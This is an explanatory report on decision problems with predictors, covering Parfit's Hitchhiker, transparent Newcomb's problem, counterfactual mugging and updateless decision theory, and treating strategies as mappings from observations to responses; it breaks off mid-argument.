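# Strategies as mappings from observations to responses in decision problems with a predictor

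## What is a decision problem with a predictor?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and how much it values the possible outcomes. In an ordinary decision problem, how the agent decides doesn't affect the situation it faces. For example, a homeowner deciding whether to buy fire insurance can take the risk of lightning as given, because lightning strikes the houses of people who would insure at the same rate as the houses of people who wouldn't.

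In a decision problem with a predictor, a person, machine or program in the agent's surroundings works out what the agent would do in a certain situation and acts on the answer. Those actions may determine whether the agent ever gets into that situation, so the way the agent decides can affect what it observes. One way to model such an agent is as a *strategy*, a function that gives a response to every possible observation. A strategy can therefore contain responses to observations that the strategy itself prevents. Two short problems show why this matters.

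### Parfit's Hitchhiker

An agent is dying in the desert when a driver pulls up. The driver wants money to take the agent to town, but the agent has none with it. It could pay only after they arrive, from a cash machine, and at that point nothing would force it to. The driver is extremely good at predicting what people will do. She takes the agent to town if she predicts that it would pay once there, and otherwise she drives off.

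The story can go three ways. Each complete course of events, or *history*, gets a number called a *utility*, which measures how much the agent values that history compared with the others:

- The driver leaves the agent in the desert: −1,000,000.
- The driver takes the agent to town and the agent pays: −50.
- The driver takes the agent to town and the agent doesn't pay: 0.

These figures come from Leong's *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (2018), a forum post about what a prediction means in this problem. This report uses them whenever the problem comes up again. Other versions set the fare at $100 or $1,000, which doesn't substantially change the problem.

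Once the agent is in town, the driver can't make it pay, and the only decision left is whether to hand over the money. Paying leads to −50 and walking away leads to 0, so walking away is better by 50. But if the driver predicts well, she doesn't pick up agents that would walk away. Those agents stay in the desert and get −1,000,000, while agents that would pay get to town and lose 50.

The problem is named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose own version is much milder, with no deaths and no numbers. In *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), a man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and he offers the only other driver a great reward for taking him home. He can't pay until they get there. He also can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away, and he is what Parfit calls "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be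 worse for him. He therefore knows that he would break his promise, and the stranger can tell, so the man spends the night in the desert. Parfit used the case to illustrate how a purely self-interested person can do worse, by his own standards, than a trustworthy one.

Parfit also considered whether the man could get home by deciding to keep his promise, and thought he could not. The man knows that paying will be worse for him once he is home, and that he never does what is worse for him, so he knows that he won't pay. Nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. If the man really can decide to pay, then he is not someone who is never self-denying. This seems right to me. Deciding in the desert to pay helps him only if it changes what he would do once he is home.

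*Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "What counts is what the man would do on arrival, and resolve in the desert helps only if it changes that."*

The imminent death and the ride to town come from a later retelling by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which the AI Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* reproduces. In his version, the agent is running out of water, both parties are perfectly selfish, and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading faces.

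### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In the original Newcomb problem, an agent faces two boxes and may take the large one alone or both. The small box holds $1,000, which the agent can see. The large box is opaque and holds $1,000,000 or nothing. A reliable predictor has already put the million in if she predicted the agent would take only the large box, or left the box empty if she predicted the agent would take both. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented it in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

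In the transparent version, the agent sees the contents of both boxes before choosing. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box if and only if she predicts that the agent would take only that box *after seeing that it is full*.

Without those last words, the rule doesn't always give exactly one correct prediction, because an agent that can see the money can respond differently to a full box and an empty one. If an agent takes both boxes when the large one is full and only the large one when it is empty, the predictor's forecast will be wrong whether or not she fills the box. If an agent takes only the large box when it is full and both when it is empty, either forecast would come true. Tying the prediction to the full box fixes both problems, because the predictor then needs to know only how the agent responds to seeing the large box full.

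Suppose the agent looks and the million is there. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only the large one yields $1,000,000, so taking both gains $1,000 with no risk. But if the predictor is good, an agent disposed to take both will find the large box empty and get only $1,000. If the predictor is perfect, such an agent never sees the full box. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* points out that three things can't all be true: a two-boxer sees the million, the million is there only if the predictor predicted one-boxing in this situation, and the predictor is never wrong.

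Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, credit the transparent version of Newcomb's problem to Gary Drescher. Drescher discusses the problem in *Good and Real* (2006), where he tries to reconcile genuine choice with a mechanical universe. The idea of showing the agent the money first may come from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), though that attribution is less certain.

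Yudkowsky and Soares regard the transparent problem and the hitchhiker problem as exactly equivalent. In both, a predictor provides a large benefit if she predicts that the agent will then give up a small sum, either by paying the driver in town or by leaving the $1,000 when the other box is visibly full. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that they are influenced by the framing, since the hitchhiker story draws attention to death in the desert and the transparent problem to the extra $1,000, and since refusing to pay someone who saved your life seems immoral in a way that outwitting a box-filler does not.

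In the transparent problem, an agent that finds the large box empty still has a choice to make, whereas the hitchhiker left in the desert has nothing further to decide. This difference doesn't affect the puzzle, but a full description of an agent in the transparent problem has to include both what it does when it sees a full box and what it does when it sees an empty one.

### Observations, responses and predictions

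Three terms apply to both problems. An *observation* is all the information the agent has when it responds. It includes what the agent sees, such as the town or the full box, and what it knows about the set-up, such as the driver's rule for picking people up. A *response* is what the agent does on receiving an observation. A *predictor* is a part of the environment whose behaviour depends on what the agent's strategy prescribes. The driver and whoever fills the boxes are both predictors.

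A *perfect predictor* is never wrong about the agent's response. Forum writers often call it Omega, although the AI Alignment Forum's *Perfect Predictor* notes that they sometimes use the same name for a predictor that is almost perfect. Many people doubt that a perfect predictor could exist. The idea is more concrete if the agent is a computer program and the predictor is given the program's source code and input. The predictor can then run the code to find the response. A hardware fault could still make the prediction wrong, but this is close enough to perfect for most purposes.

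We need *expected utility* to work out how accurately the driver must predict before it is worth being the kind of agent that pays. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The *Decision Theory FAQ* co-written by crazy88 illustrates it with a choice between a certain $1 million and a 50% chance of $3 million. If someone assigns a utility of 0 to getting nothing, 1,000 to $1 million and 1,500 to $3 million, the certain million has an expected utility of 1,000 and the gamble has 750, even though the gamble is worth more in dollars on average.

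Suppose the driver is right 99% of the time about both payers and non-payers. An agent that would pay gets the lift 99% of the time and is mistakenly left behind 1% of the time, so its expected utility is about −10,050. An agent that wouldn't pay gets a free ride 1% of the time and stays in the desert the other 99%, so its expected utility is −990,000. Even at 51% accuracy, the payer does better, with about −490,000 against −510,000. The problem therefore doesn't require a driver with supernatural powers. An article also called *Parfit's Hitchhiker* argues that a driver who is fairly good at reading faces is enough, provided the agent values the increase in its chances of survival at more than the fare.

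### What the standard theories recommend

The two best-known theories of rational choice are causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they would bring about, and evidential decision theory, which ranks them by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them, given what one already knows. In the original Newcomb problem, causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, while evidential decision theory, in its standard form, recommends taking one. Both theories recommend keeping the $50 once the agent has seen the town, and taking both boxes once the agent has seen the full box.

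Causal and evidential decision theorists refuse to pay for slightly different reasons. Once in town, a causal decision theorist sees no further benefit that paying could bring about. An evidential decision theorist already knows she is in town, so paying would give her no welcome evidence of a rescue, only the bad news that she has less money. Either way, a driver who knows that her passenger follows one of these theories, and will still follow it in town, has no reason to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares think this counts against the theories, but defenders of causal decision theory, responding to the original Newcomb problem, say that it merely rewards irrationality.

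### The agent that never pays

All of this depends on comparing an agent that pays in town with an agent that never does. The comparison is easy to understand when the driver is imperfect. Leong imagines a driver who draws a random number from 1 to 10,000, picks up anyone if the number is 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. If she draws 120, she leaves a non-payer in the desert. On a day when she draws 1, the same agent gets to town and leaves without paying, which is what "never pays in town" means.

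This picture doesn't work without the random number. A perfect driver never brings a non-payer to town, so it is contradictory to suppose that such an agent is there. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so one could prove both that the agent pays and that it doesn't. Yet the driver is supposed to have left this agent behind *because of* what it would do in town. Leong remarks that readers of the forum LessWrong largely agree that one ought to pay a perfect driver, but that the problem is surprisingly hard to define formally. Paying looks obviously better than never paying, but one side of that comparison seems to describe something that cannot happen. It is therefore unclear what we are evaluating when we ask about an agent that never pays in town.

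## How is a strategy written down, and how is its expected utility calculated?

The phrase "this agent never pays in town" is easier to understand if it describes a function rather than an event. An agent's way of deciding can return "don't pay" for the input "town" even if that input never arrives, just as a pocket calculator returns 56 for 7 × 8 even if nobody presses those keys.

Let O be the set of possible observations and A the set of possible responses. A strategy π is a function from O to A, which gives one response, π(o), for each observation o. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, O contains "full" and "empty", and A contains "take only the large box" and "take both". Either response can go with either observation, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 strategies. In general, the number of strategies is the number of responses raised to the power of the number of observations, or |A|^|O|.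 The hitchhiker makes a decision only when it observes "town", so it has two strategies.

The number of strategies grows very fast with the number of possible observations. If an observation consists of ten yes-or-no facts, there are 1,024 possible observations, and with two possible responses to each, there are 2^1024 strategies, a number with 309 digits. Nobody can score that many strategies one at a time, so it matters a lot whether there is a shortcut.

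A strategy can be written as a table that lists the agent's response to each observation. The table leaves out how the agent reasons, so two agents that reason differently but respond alike to every observation have the same strategy.

### Expected utility

Each history h has a utility U(h). Let P(h | π) be the probability that h is what happens if the agent has strategy π. The expected utility of the strategy is then

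$$EU(\pi)=\sum_{h} P(h\mid\pi)\,U(h)$$

The probabilities in EU(π) are the ones the agent has before it observes anything. *Updateless decision theory* (UDT) is the view that an agent should follow the strategy with the highest EU(π). Wei Dai proposed it on LessWrong in 2009. The forum's article *Updateless Decision Theory* contrasts it with causal and evidential decision theory, which both pick the best action given the agent's beliefs at the moment of choice.

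In the formula, the probability of a history depends on the whole strategy π, not just on the responses the agent makes in that history. For example, when the driver leaves the agent in the desert, the agent never observes the town, but the probability of that history still depends on π(town) because the driver acts on that response. An ordinary problem can be simulated by giving the agent an observation, waiting for the response and continuing from there. This doesn't work for the hitchhiker, because determining whether the driver stops requires the agent's response to an observation it may never receive.

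### An ordinary problem

Suppose an agent hears a weather forecast and then leaves home with or without an umbrella. The forecaster predicts rain on 40% of days, and it rains on 75% of those. On the other 60% of days the forecast is dry, and it rains on 10% of those. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of −2 whatever the weather, getting soaked without it −10, and walking in the dry without it 0. There are two observations and two responses, so again there are four strategies:

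| If the forecast is rain | If the forecast is dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| carry | carry | −2.0 |
| carry | leave | −1.4 |
| leave | carry | −4.2 |
| leave | leave | −3.6 |

The expected utility of −1.4 is the sum of each history's utility multiplied by its probability. On 40% of days the agent carries the umbrella, which contributes 0.4 × −2 = −0.8. On 6% of days the forecast is dry but it rains, which contributes 0.06 × −10 = −0.6. On the remaining 54% the agent has no umbrella and it doesn't rain, which contributes nothing.

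Most people would wait for the forecast and then decide, without drawing up this table. After a forecast of rain, carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of −2 and leaving it has 0.75 × −10 = −7.5, so the agent should carry it. After a dry forecast, carrying it has an expected utility of −2 and leaving it has −1, so the agent should leave it. Together, these two choices form the best strategy in the table.

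### Why one observation at a time usually works

This agreement is easy to prove. Assume that each history contains exactly one observation. Assume also that P(o | π), the probability of receiving observation o, is the same number P(o) for every strategy, and that once the agent has received o, what follows depends on the strategy only through π(o). Write V(o, a) for the expected utility of giving response a after observing o. Grouping the histories by their observation gives

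$$EU(\pi)=\sum_{o} P(o)\,V(o,\pi(o))$$

Each term of this sum depends on the agent's response to only one observation, so maximizing each term separately maximizes the sum. The agent can therefore find a best strategy by choosing, for each observation o, the response a with the highest V(o, a). With 1,024 observations and two possible responses to each, this requires 2,048 values of V instead of a search through 2^1024 strategies.

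Suppose a person sees a signal y, such as a sales forecast, and then takes an action whose payoff depends on an unknown state θ, such as demand. The person can choose the whole rule a(y) in advance, or wait for the signal and choose the best action then. Economists teach as a standard result that both methods give the same answer. Holmstrom notes in his lecture notes *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2003) that this is because a rule is optimal in advance exactly when its action is optimal after every signal. The calculation uses a joint probability p(y, θ) that does not depend on the rule.

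The idea of scoring whole strategies predates the literature on predictors. Wald (1950) built a general theory of statistics on it in *Statistical Decision Functions*. His decision function specifies, for every set of data a statistician might have at a given stage, whether to reach a verdict or collect more data, and which data to collect. One of his examples is an inspector who must accept or reject a batch of goods without knowing how many are defective. Wald scored a decision function by its *risk*, the expected loss from wrong verdicts plus the expected cost of collecting the data. If the statistician has prior probabilities for the possible states of the world, she can average the risk over them and pick the function with the lowest average. This is the same as maximising EU(π), apart from the sign.

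Wald defined the best function by comparing it with all the others, but in a simple example he found it by choosing the best decision for each sample separately. The example has two hypotheses, and accepting the false one gives a loss of 1. After seeing the sample, the statistician works out which hypothesis is more probable given that sample and accepts it. She doesn't need to consider samples she might have drawn but didn't.

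Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, compared the two procedures, using names from game theory. In the *normal form*, the decision maker chooses among complete strategies, each of which picks an experiment and assigns an act to every possible result. In the *extensive form*, the decision maker finds the best act for each possible result separately, then uses those answers to choose the experiment. Raiffa and Schlaifer proved that both lead to the same course of action, and used only the extensive form for the rest of the book. They objected, among other things, that the normal form requires someone who already has a result to settle what they would have done after every other result before acting on it.

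Their example is an electronic component that may need adjusting by hand before installation. A test is available, but it is expensive and sometimes wrong. The normal form has six strategies, two without the test and four with it. The extensive-form calculation starts with the last decision and works backwards. After a good test result, leaving the component alone is worth 85 and adjusting it is worth 68, so the best act is to leave it alone. After a bad result, the best act is to adjust it, which is worth 65. The probabilities of the two results are 0.55 and 0.45, so testing is worth 0.55 × 85 + 0.45 × 65 = 76. Adjusting the component without testing it is worth 82, so that is the best plan.

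The classical theory allows agents to influence their own observations. The decision maker in this example gets a test result only if they run the test, and Wald's statistician chooses which data to look at next. But the influence always runs from an earlier choice to a later observation. Raiffa and Schlaifer write the probability of a result z as P(z | e), where e is the experiment. This probability may depend on e, but it doesn't depend on what the decision maker would do after seeing z, so working backwards is safe.

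### What a predictor changes

The driver makes the probability of reaching town depend on what the agent would do in town. P(o | π) is then no longer the same for every strategy, and the sum becomes

$$EU(\pi)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid\pi)\,V(o,\pi(o))$$

This method applies to the hitchhiker if being left in the desert counts as an observation with only one possible response. (Raiffa and Schlaifer use a similar device, a dummy result for the case where nobody runs the test.) With the driver who is right 99% of the time, the sum gives the same figures as before, about −10,050 for paying and −990,000 for not paying.

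Switching from paying to not paying changes the utility in the town from −50 to 0, but it also moves 98 percentage points of probability from the town to the desert. The proof fails here because it relied on changing one response without affecting the other terms, and the desert term also depends on π(town).

The same thing happens in the transparent Newcomb problem. Suppose the predictor is perfect and each dollar counts as one unit of utility:

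| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | What the agent finds | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| take only the large box | take only the large box | full | 1,000,000 |
| take only the large box | take both | full | 1,000,000 |
| take both | take only the large box | empty | 0 |
| take both | take both | empty | 1,000 |

An agent that considers each observation separately takes both boxes whether the large one is full (1,001,000 is more than 1,000,000) or empty (1,000 is more than 0). This strategy is in the bottom row and yields 1,000. No strategy yields the 1,001,000 that made taking both boxes look attractive, so that figure doesn't appear in the last column.

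Even when a predictor doesn't change the probability of any observation, the strategy with the highest average payoff can require an action that leaves the agent with less money after a particular observation. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) discusses the counterfactual mugging problem, in which an agent starts with 100 dollars and a predictor, Omega, looks at the result of a coin toss. On heads, Omega asks for the 100 dollars. On tails, Omega pays the agent 10,000 dollars if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the money on heads. The agent observes heads half the time whatever its strategy. If Omega is perfect, an agent that hands over the money ends up with 0 dollars on heads and 10,100 on tails, an average of 5,050. An agent that refuses has 100 dollars either way. Once the coin has landed heads, however, refusing leaves the agent with 100 dollars and handing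 over the money leaves it with 0.

P(o | π) is constant here, but what happens on tails depends on the response to heads. The proof therefore needs both the assumption about how probable an observation is and the assumption about what follows it. If either fails, a single response can appear in several terms of the sum, and the agent can't safely choose it by looking at only one of them.

### The environment as a program

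Dai's post also contains a convenient way of writing such problems down. He treats the world as a computer program that runs the agent's decision procedure as a subroutine. Such a *world program* calls the agent's strategy wherever the outcome depends on it. With a perfect driver, the hitchhiker problem looks like this:

```python
def world(strategy):
    if strategy("town") == "pay":        # the driver's prediction
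        if strategy("town") == "pay":    # what the agent does in town
            return -50
        else:
            return 0
    else:
        return -1_000_000                # left in the desert
```

The program calls the strategy twice with the same input, once for the prediction and once for the act. Running the program on a strategy gives the strategy's score. If `strategy("town")` is "pay", both tests succeed and the program returns −50. If it is "don't pay", the first test fails and the program returns −1,000,000. A function always gives the same output for the same input, so no strategy can pass the first test and fail the second, and the program never reaches the line that returns 0.

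The calculation for the non-payer uses the value of the function at "town" and then follows the branch in which the agent stays in the desert. This gives −1,000,000 without describing a non-payer in town, which would be an impossible event.

Chance is easy to add by giving the program a random draw as another input. Leong's driver picks up anyone on one draw in 10,000, so the program's first test becomes `draw == 1 or strategy("town") == "pay"`. An agent that pays still gets −50 every time. An agent that doesn't pay now reaches the line that returns 0 on one draw and gets −1,000,000 on the other 9,999, for an average of −999,900.

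In real life the driver doesn't run the agent's own code, and Dai allows for this. If a program calls a different subroutine that always gives the same output as the agent's, the two are logically equivalent, so the agent's choice of output also determines what that subroutine returns. A looser relationship can be enough. In his program for counterfactual mugging, the act is a call to `S("heads")`, where S is the agent's decision procedure, but the prediction is a call to a separate function, `Omega_Predict(S, "heads")`. The agent has to examine that function and judge how accurate it is. Handing over the money is better if it makes the prediction "give $100" sufficiently more likely.

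The best strategy depends on how one writes the program. Suppose we replace the first test with a variable, `prediction`, whose value is already fixed when the program starts. If the prediction is "pay", an agent that pays gets −50 and one that doesn't gets 0. If it is "don't pay", both get −1,000,000. Not paying is therefore never worse and sometimes better. This version treats the prediction as a settled fact about the past, much as a causal decision theorist in town would. The formula for EU(π) doesn't determine which program is right, because we can apply it only after choosing how to model the driver. I think the version with two calls fits the story better, because the driver's prediction depends on what the agent would do, and a fixed variable leaves that out.

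One major open problem Dai lists is how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about a program. The translation takes a few lines for the hitchhiker, but nobody knows how to do it for an agent in the real world.

### McAllister's version

The hitchhiker's world program is short enough to run in one's head. An agent might instead be unsure which program describes its world, or be unable to work out what a long program does. In 2011, Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restated Dai's proposals in a form that covers these cases. The later of the two, UDT1.1, has the following ingredients:

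- a sequence of programs P₁, P₂, … that the agent cares about;
- a set X of inputs and a set Y of outputs;
- a set I of mappings f from X to Y, which are the ones the agent's algorithm might be implementing, for all it knows;
- for each program, a set of *execution histories*, the ways in which the program might run;
- a utility U(E) for each sequence E = ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩ that contains one execution history for each program;
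- a "mathematical intuition" M, where M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm were to implement f.

The algorithm scores each mapping by

$$EU(f)=\sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

The algorithm picks a mapping f\* with the highest expected utility, and when an input x arrives, it returns f\*(x). The expected utility calculation doesn't use x. McAllister points out that if the algorithm stores f\*, it never has to calculate another expected utility.

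This is mostly the earlier formula in different notation. Inputs correspond to observations, outputs to responses, f to π, and M(f, E) to P(h | π). But utilities are now assigned to whole sequences of histories, so an agent can care about how events in one program combine with events in another. Dai notes that if the agent's preferences about each program don't depend on what happens in the others, it needs only a probability for each program and a utility function for each program's histories.

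For the hitchhiker with a perfect driver, there is one program, X contains only "town", and I contains two mappings. M gives probability 1 to "reaches town and pays" for the mapping that pays, and probability 1 to "left in the desert" for the mapping that doesn't. Every other value of M is 0, so the mappings again score −50 and −1,000,000, respectively. With the 99% driver, M gives probability 0.01 to "left in the desert" for the mapping that pays, which lowers that mapping's score to about −10,050.

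In Dai's original version, UDT1, M takes an input and a single output instead of a mapping, and the algorithm chooses its output for the input it has received. Dai replaced UDT1 because outputs chosen separately can be poorly coordinated.

The hard parts of these problems are all left to M. Its values must already reflect how accurate the driver is and that her prediction depends on the agent. McAllister says that Dai generally supposes M has complete access to the programs' source code, though the formalism doesn't require this. M only needs enough information to give probabilities to the possible histories. Even full access wouldn't guarantee certainty, because an agent can have a program's source code and still be unable to work out what the program will do. Dai's post assumes a subroutine that "somehow" forms beliefs about such things, and treats the reasoning behind them as an open problem.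 M must also supply a probability for every mapping in I, although the algorithm implements only one of them, and neither Dai's post nor McAllister's note explains where the probabilities for the others could come from.

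## Why does a strategy contain responses that are never used?

In the hitchhiker problem, the non-payer's whole strategy is to respond to "town" with "don't pay". If the driver predicts perfectly, the agent never uses this response. It still has to be kept in the strategy, although some other unused responses can be dropped without loss.

A strategy π *reaches* an observation o if P(o | π) is greater than zero. If π doesn't reach o, then π(o) is an *unused response*. Observations differ in which strategies reach them:

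- Every strategy reaches a forecast of rain in the umbrella problem, and heads in counterfactual mugging.
- Some strategies reach the town when the driver is perfect, and others don't. The same goes for the full box and the empty box in the transparent Newcomb problem.
- No strategy reaches a demand for $1,000 from a driver who only ever charges $50.

*A Short Note on UDT* (Leong, 2018) introduces terms for the middle case. It calls an observation *conditionally consistent* if some agents can receive it and others can't, and calls these agents *compatible* and *incompatible* with it, respectively. So the town is conditionally consistent, payers are compatible with it and non-payers are incompatible.

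Whether a strategy has unused responses depends on how accurate the predictor is. A driver who is right 99% of the time sometimes brings a non-payer to town, so payers and non-payers both reach the town in some cases, and neither strategy has an unused response. Unused responses appear in this problem only when the driver's chance of a mistake is exactly zero.

Suppose we delete the non-payer's response to "town" because it is unused. We could only learn that it is unused by looking it up, because the driver acts on it. Without it, the driver has nothing to act on, and the world program fails at its first line. We would still know that the agent is in the desert, but nothing in the model would explain why.

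Requiring a response to every observation demands little of an agent. *A Short Note on UDT* points out that an agent that receives an input must respond somehow, even if it only does nothing or crashes.

### Which unused responses matter

In the transparent Newcomb problem, some unused responses affect the payoff and others don't. A strategy in this problem is a pair of responses, the first to a full large box and the second to an empty one. For example, an agent with the strategy (one, two) takes only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty.

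Call the predictor's usual rule *rule A*: she fills the large box if and only if she predicts that the agent would take one box on seeing it full. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an article on a site for explaining technical ideas, states the problem this way. With a perfect predictor, each strategy has one unused response:

| Strategy | What the agent finds | Unused response | Does the predictor consult it? | Payoff |
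|---|---|---|---|---|
| (one, one) | full | one box if empty | no | $1,000,000 |
| (one, two) | full | both boxes if empty | no | $1,000,000 |
| (two, one) | empty | both boxes if full | yes | $0 |
| (two, two) | empty | both boxes if full | yes | $1,000 |

An agent with (two, two) never sees a full box, but changing its response to a full box would raise its payoff from $1,000 to $1,000,000. For an agent with (one, one), which never sees an empty box, changing the response to an empty box would make no difference, because the predictor doesn't consider that response and the agent never gives it.

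This is why (one, one) and (one, two) tie. Updateless decision theory therefore doesn't settle what the agent should do on finding the box empty. This is harmless if the predictor is perfect. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, the agent sometimes finds an empty box, and (one, two) then earns an extra $1,000. Its expected payoff is $990,010, compared with $990,000 for (one, one). This $10 gap approaches zero as the predictor's error rate approaches zero.

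Arbital makes the predictor fallible so that an agent looking at a full box doesn't have to reason about doing something impossible. In its version, everyone who has seen a full box so far has taken only that box, which is how we know that the predictor is accurate. Some people who found the box empty were indignant, presumably because they believed they would have left the $1,000 behind if it had been full. Nobody can check this, because they never saw a full box, but the article concludes from the predictor's record in the testable cases that they are probably wrong about themselves.

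In the examples so far, the unused responses that the predictor consults belong to strategies that do badly, but they can also belong to the best strategy. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a blackmail problem that they credit to Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She can start a program that will publish the information unless the agent wires her $1,000, and once it is running she can't stop it herself. She is a perfect predictor, and she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent would pay on receiving a letter from her.

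An agent that would pay gets the letter and loses $1,000, while an agent that would refuse never gets it. The second agent never uses its response of refusing, but it keeps its money because its strategy contains that response.

If the blackmailer makes mistakes, the refusal is no longer entirely unused. Suppose that with probability 0.09% she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. A refuser then loses $1,000,000 on those occasions, or $900 on average, which is still less than the $1,000 that a payer loses. The break-even error rate is 0.1%. (The paper says that the agent should pay at an error rate of 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average, so this is presumably a slip for 0.11%.)

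### When a rule allows no history, or two

Rule A ties the prediction to one particular observation. Under a more natural-sounding rule, *rule B*, the large box is full exactly when the agent actually takes one box. But as noted in the first section, one strategy then has no correct prediction and another has two.

For each strategy, we suppose first that the box is full and then that it is empty. In each case, we look up what the agent does and check whether the contents agree with the rule. If they do, the history is *consistent*.

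| Strategy | If the box is full | If the box is empty | Consistent histories | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (one, one) | takes one: allowed | takes one: not allowed | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| (one, two) | takes one: allowed | takes both: allowed | 2 | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| (two, one) | takes both: not allowed | takes one: not allowed | 0 | none |
| (two, two) | takes both: not allowed | takes both: allowed | 1 | $1,000 |

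For a given strategy, let f(x) be the contents that rule B requires when the agent sees contents x. A consistent history is a *fixed point* of f, a value of x for which f(x) = x, so a strategy has as many consistent histories as f has fixed points. With (one, one), f always returns "full", and with (two, two) it always returns "empty", so each has one fixed point. With (one, two), f returns its input, so both values are fixed points. With (two, one), f swaps the two values and has no fixed point.

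Neither problem strategy has a well-defined expected utility. For (one, two), rule B doesn't assign probabilities to the two histories, so the expected payoff could be anything from $1,000 to $1,000,000. For (two, one), there is no history to assign a utility to. An agent might reasonably pick (one, one) anyway, since no strategy with a consistent history can yield more than $1,000,000. But the instruction "choose the strategy with the highest expected utility" has no exact meaning when one of the strategies has no expected utility.

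For the formula EU(π) to work, the environment must therefore determine exactly one probability distribution over histories for each strategy. If nothing is left to chance, this means exactly one consistent history per strategy. A world program that always finishes running meets the condition automatically. Here is one for rule A:

```python
def world_a(strategy):
    if strategy("full") == "one":        # the prediction
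        seen, prize = "full", 1_000_000
    else:
        seen, prize = "empty", 0
    if strategy(seen) == "one":          # what the agent does
        return prize
    else:
        return prize + 1_000
```

Nobody can write rule B directly in this form, because the program would have to compute what the agent does before filling the box, but what the agent does depends on what is in the box.

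### Repairing the rule

One repair is to tell the predictor what to do when both forecasts would come true. If she fills the box in such cases, (one, two) gets $1,000,000, and if she leaves it empty, (one, two) gets $1,000. No forecast is correct for (two, one), so she also needs a default for agents she is bound to predict wrongly.

These choices affect which strategy is best, even though they apply only where rule B doesn't give a single answer. If the predictor fills the box in a tie and leaves it empty by default, all four strategies get the same payoffs as under rule A. If she does the opposite, the box is full exactly when the agent would take one box on seeing it *empty*. An agent with (two, one) then finds a full box, takes both and leaves with $1,001,000, so the most awkward strategy under rule B becomes the best of the four.

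Another idea is to let the predictor randomise. Suppose she fills the box with probability p, and we require p to equal the overall probability that the agent takes one box. If the agent takes one box with probability a when the box is full and b when it is empty, then

$$p = pa+(1-p)b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{b}{1-a+b}$$

unless a = 1 and b = 0. For (two, one), a = 0 and b = 1, which gives p = 1/2 and an expected payoff of $500,500. So every strategy now has at least one solution. But the predictor has become a strange sort of predictor. Against (two, one) she fills the box exactly as often as the agent takes one box, and she is wrong every single time. Randomising also does nothing for (one, two), which is the exception to the formula: any value of p satisfies the requirement.

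We could also forbid the troublesome strategies. Arbital describes the difficulty in terms of "every possible agent", and if no agent is allowed to respond as (two, one) does, the predictor never faces an impossible case. But the list of available strategies then depends on the predictor's limitations, although nothing physically stops an agent from taking both boxes when it sees a full one and one box when it sees an empty one.

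Rule A avoids all this, because the strategy contains the same response to a full box whether or not the predictor goes on to fill the box. This seems the cleanest fix, but it has a slightly different problem, which is that the predictor does not forecast what an agent with an empty box will do.

### Moves that a player rules out in game theory

Game theorists have lived with unused responses for a long time. In a game where players take turns, a strategy specifies a move for every point at which it could be the player's turn, including points that the player's own earlier moves rule out. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, illustrate this with a short game. Player 1 chooses A or B, and B ends the game. After A, player 2 chooses C or D, and D ends the game. After C, player 1 chooses E or F, and the game is over. The payoffs below are one way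 to put numbers on the players' preferences:

| Course of the game | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 1 |
| A, D | 1 | 3 |
| A, C, E | 3 | 4 |
| A, C, F | 4 | 2 |

Player 1 has four strategies: AE, AF, BE and BF. BE and BF always lead to the same result, because B ends the game before player 1 can choose between E and F. A *reduced strategy* omits moves at points that the player's own earlier moves make unreachable. BE and BF both reduce to B, so player 1's three reduced strategies are AE, AF and B.

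A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that reduced strategies would be enough if we cared only about Nash equilibrium, since the deleted moves can't affect how the game turns out.

They do affect whether B was a sensible choice. If player 2 expects E, she will respond to A with C, because 4 is more than 3, and player 1 would get 3 by opening with A instead of 2 by opening with B. If she expects F, she will respond with D, and player 1 would get 1 by opening with A. So player 1 has a good reason to play B only if player 2 expects F, a move that B prevents. *Subgame perfect equilibrium* takes this into account by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches, so we need to know the moves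 at those points too.

Calling all this a plan is odd, because nobody needs a plan for a situation that the plan itself excludes. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest reading the extra moves as the other players' beliefs about what the player would do after departing from the plan. They admit that this reading fits awkwardly with talk of players choosing their strategies, since people don't normally choose what others believe. Rubinstein had already argued in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (1991) that the usual interpretation of "strategy" doesn't match the way game theorists use the term. He prefers to view an equilibrium strategy as a description of a player's plan together with the considerations that make the plan optimal.

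The belief reading fits a predictor fairly well, because the driver actually has a belief about what the agent would do in town, and by stipulation her belief depends on the agent's strategy. But the comparison fails in two ways.

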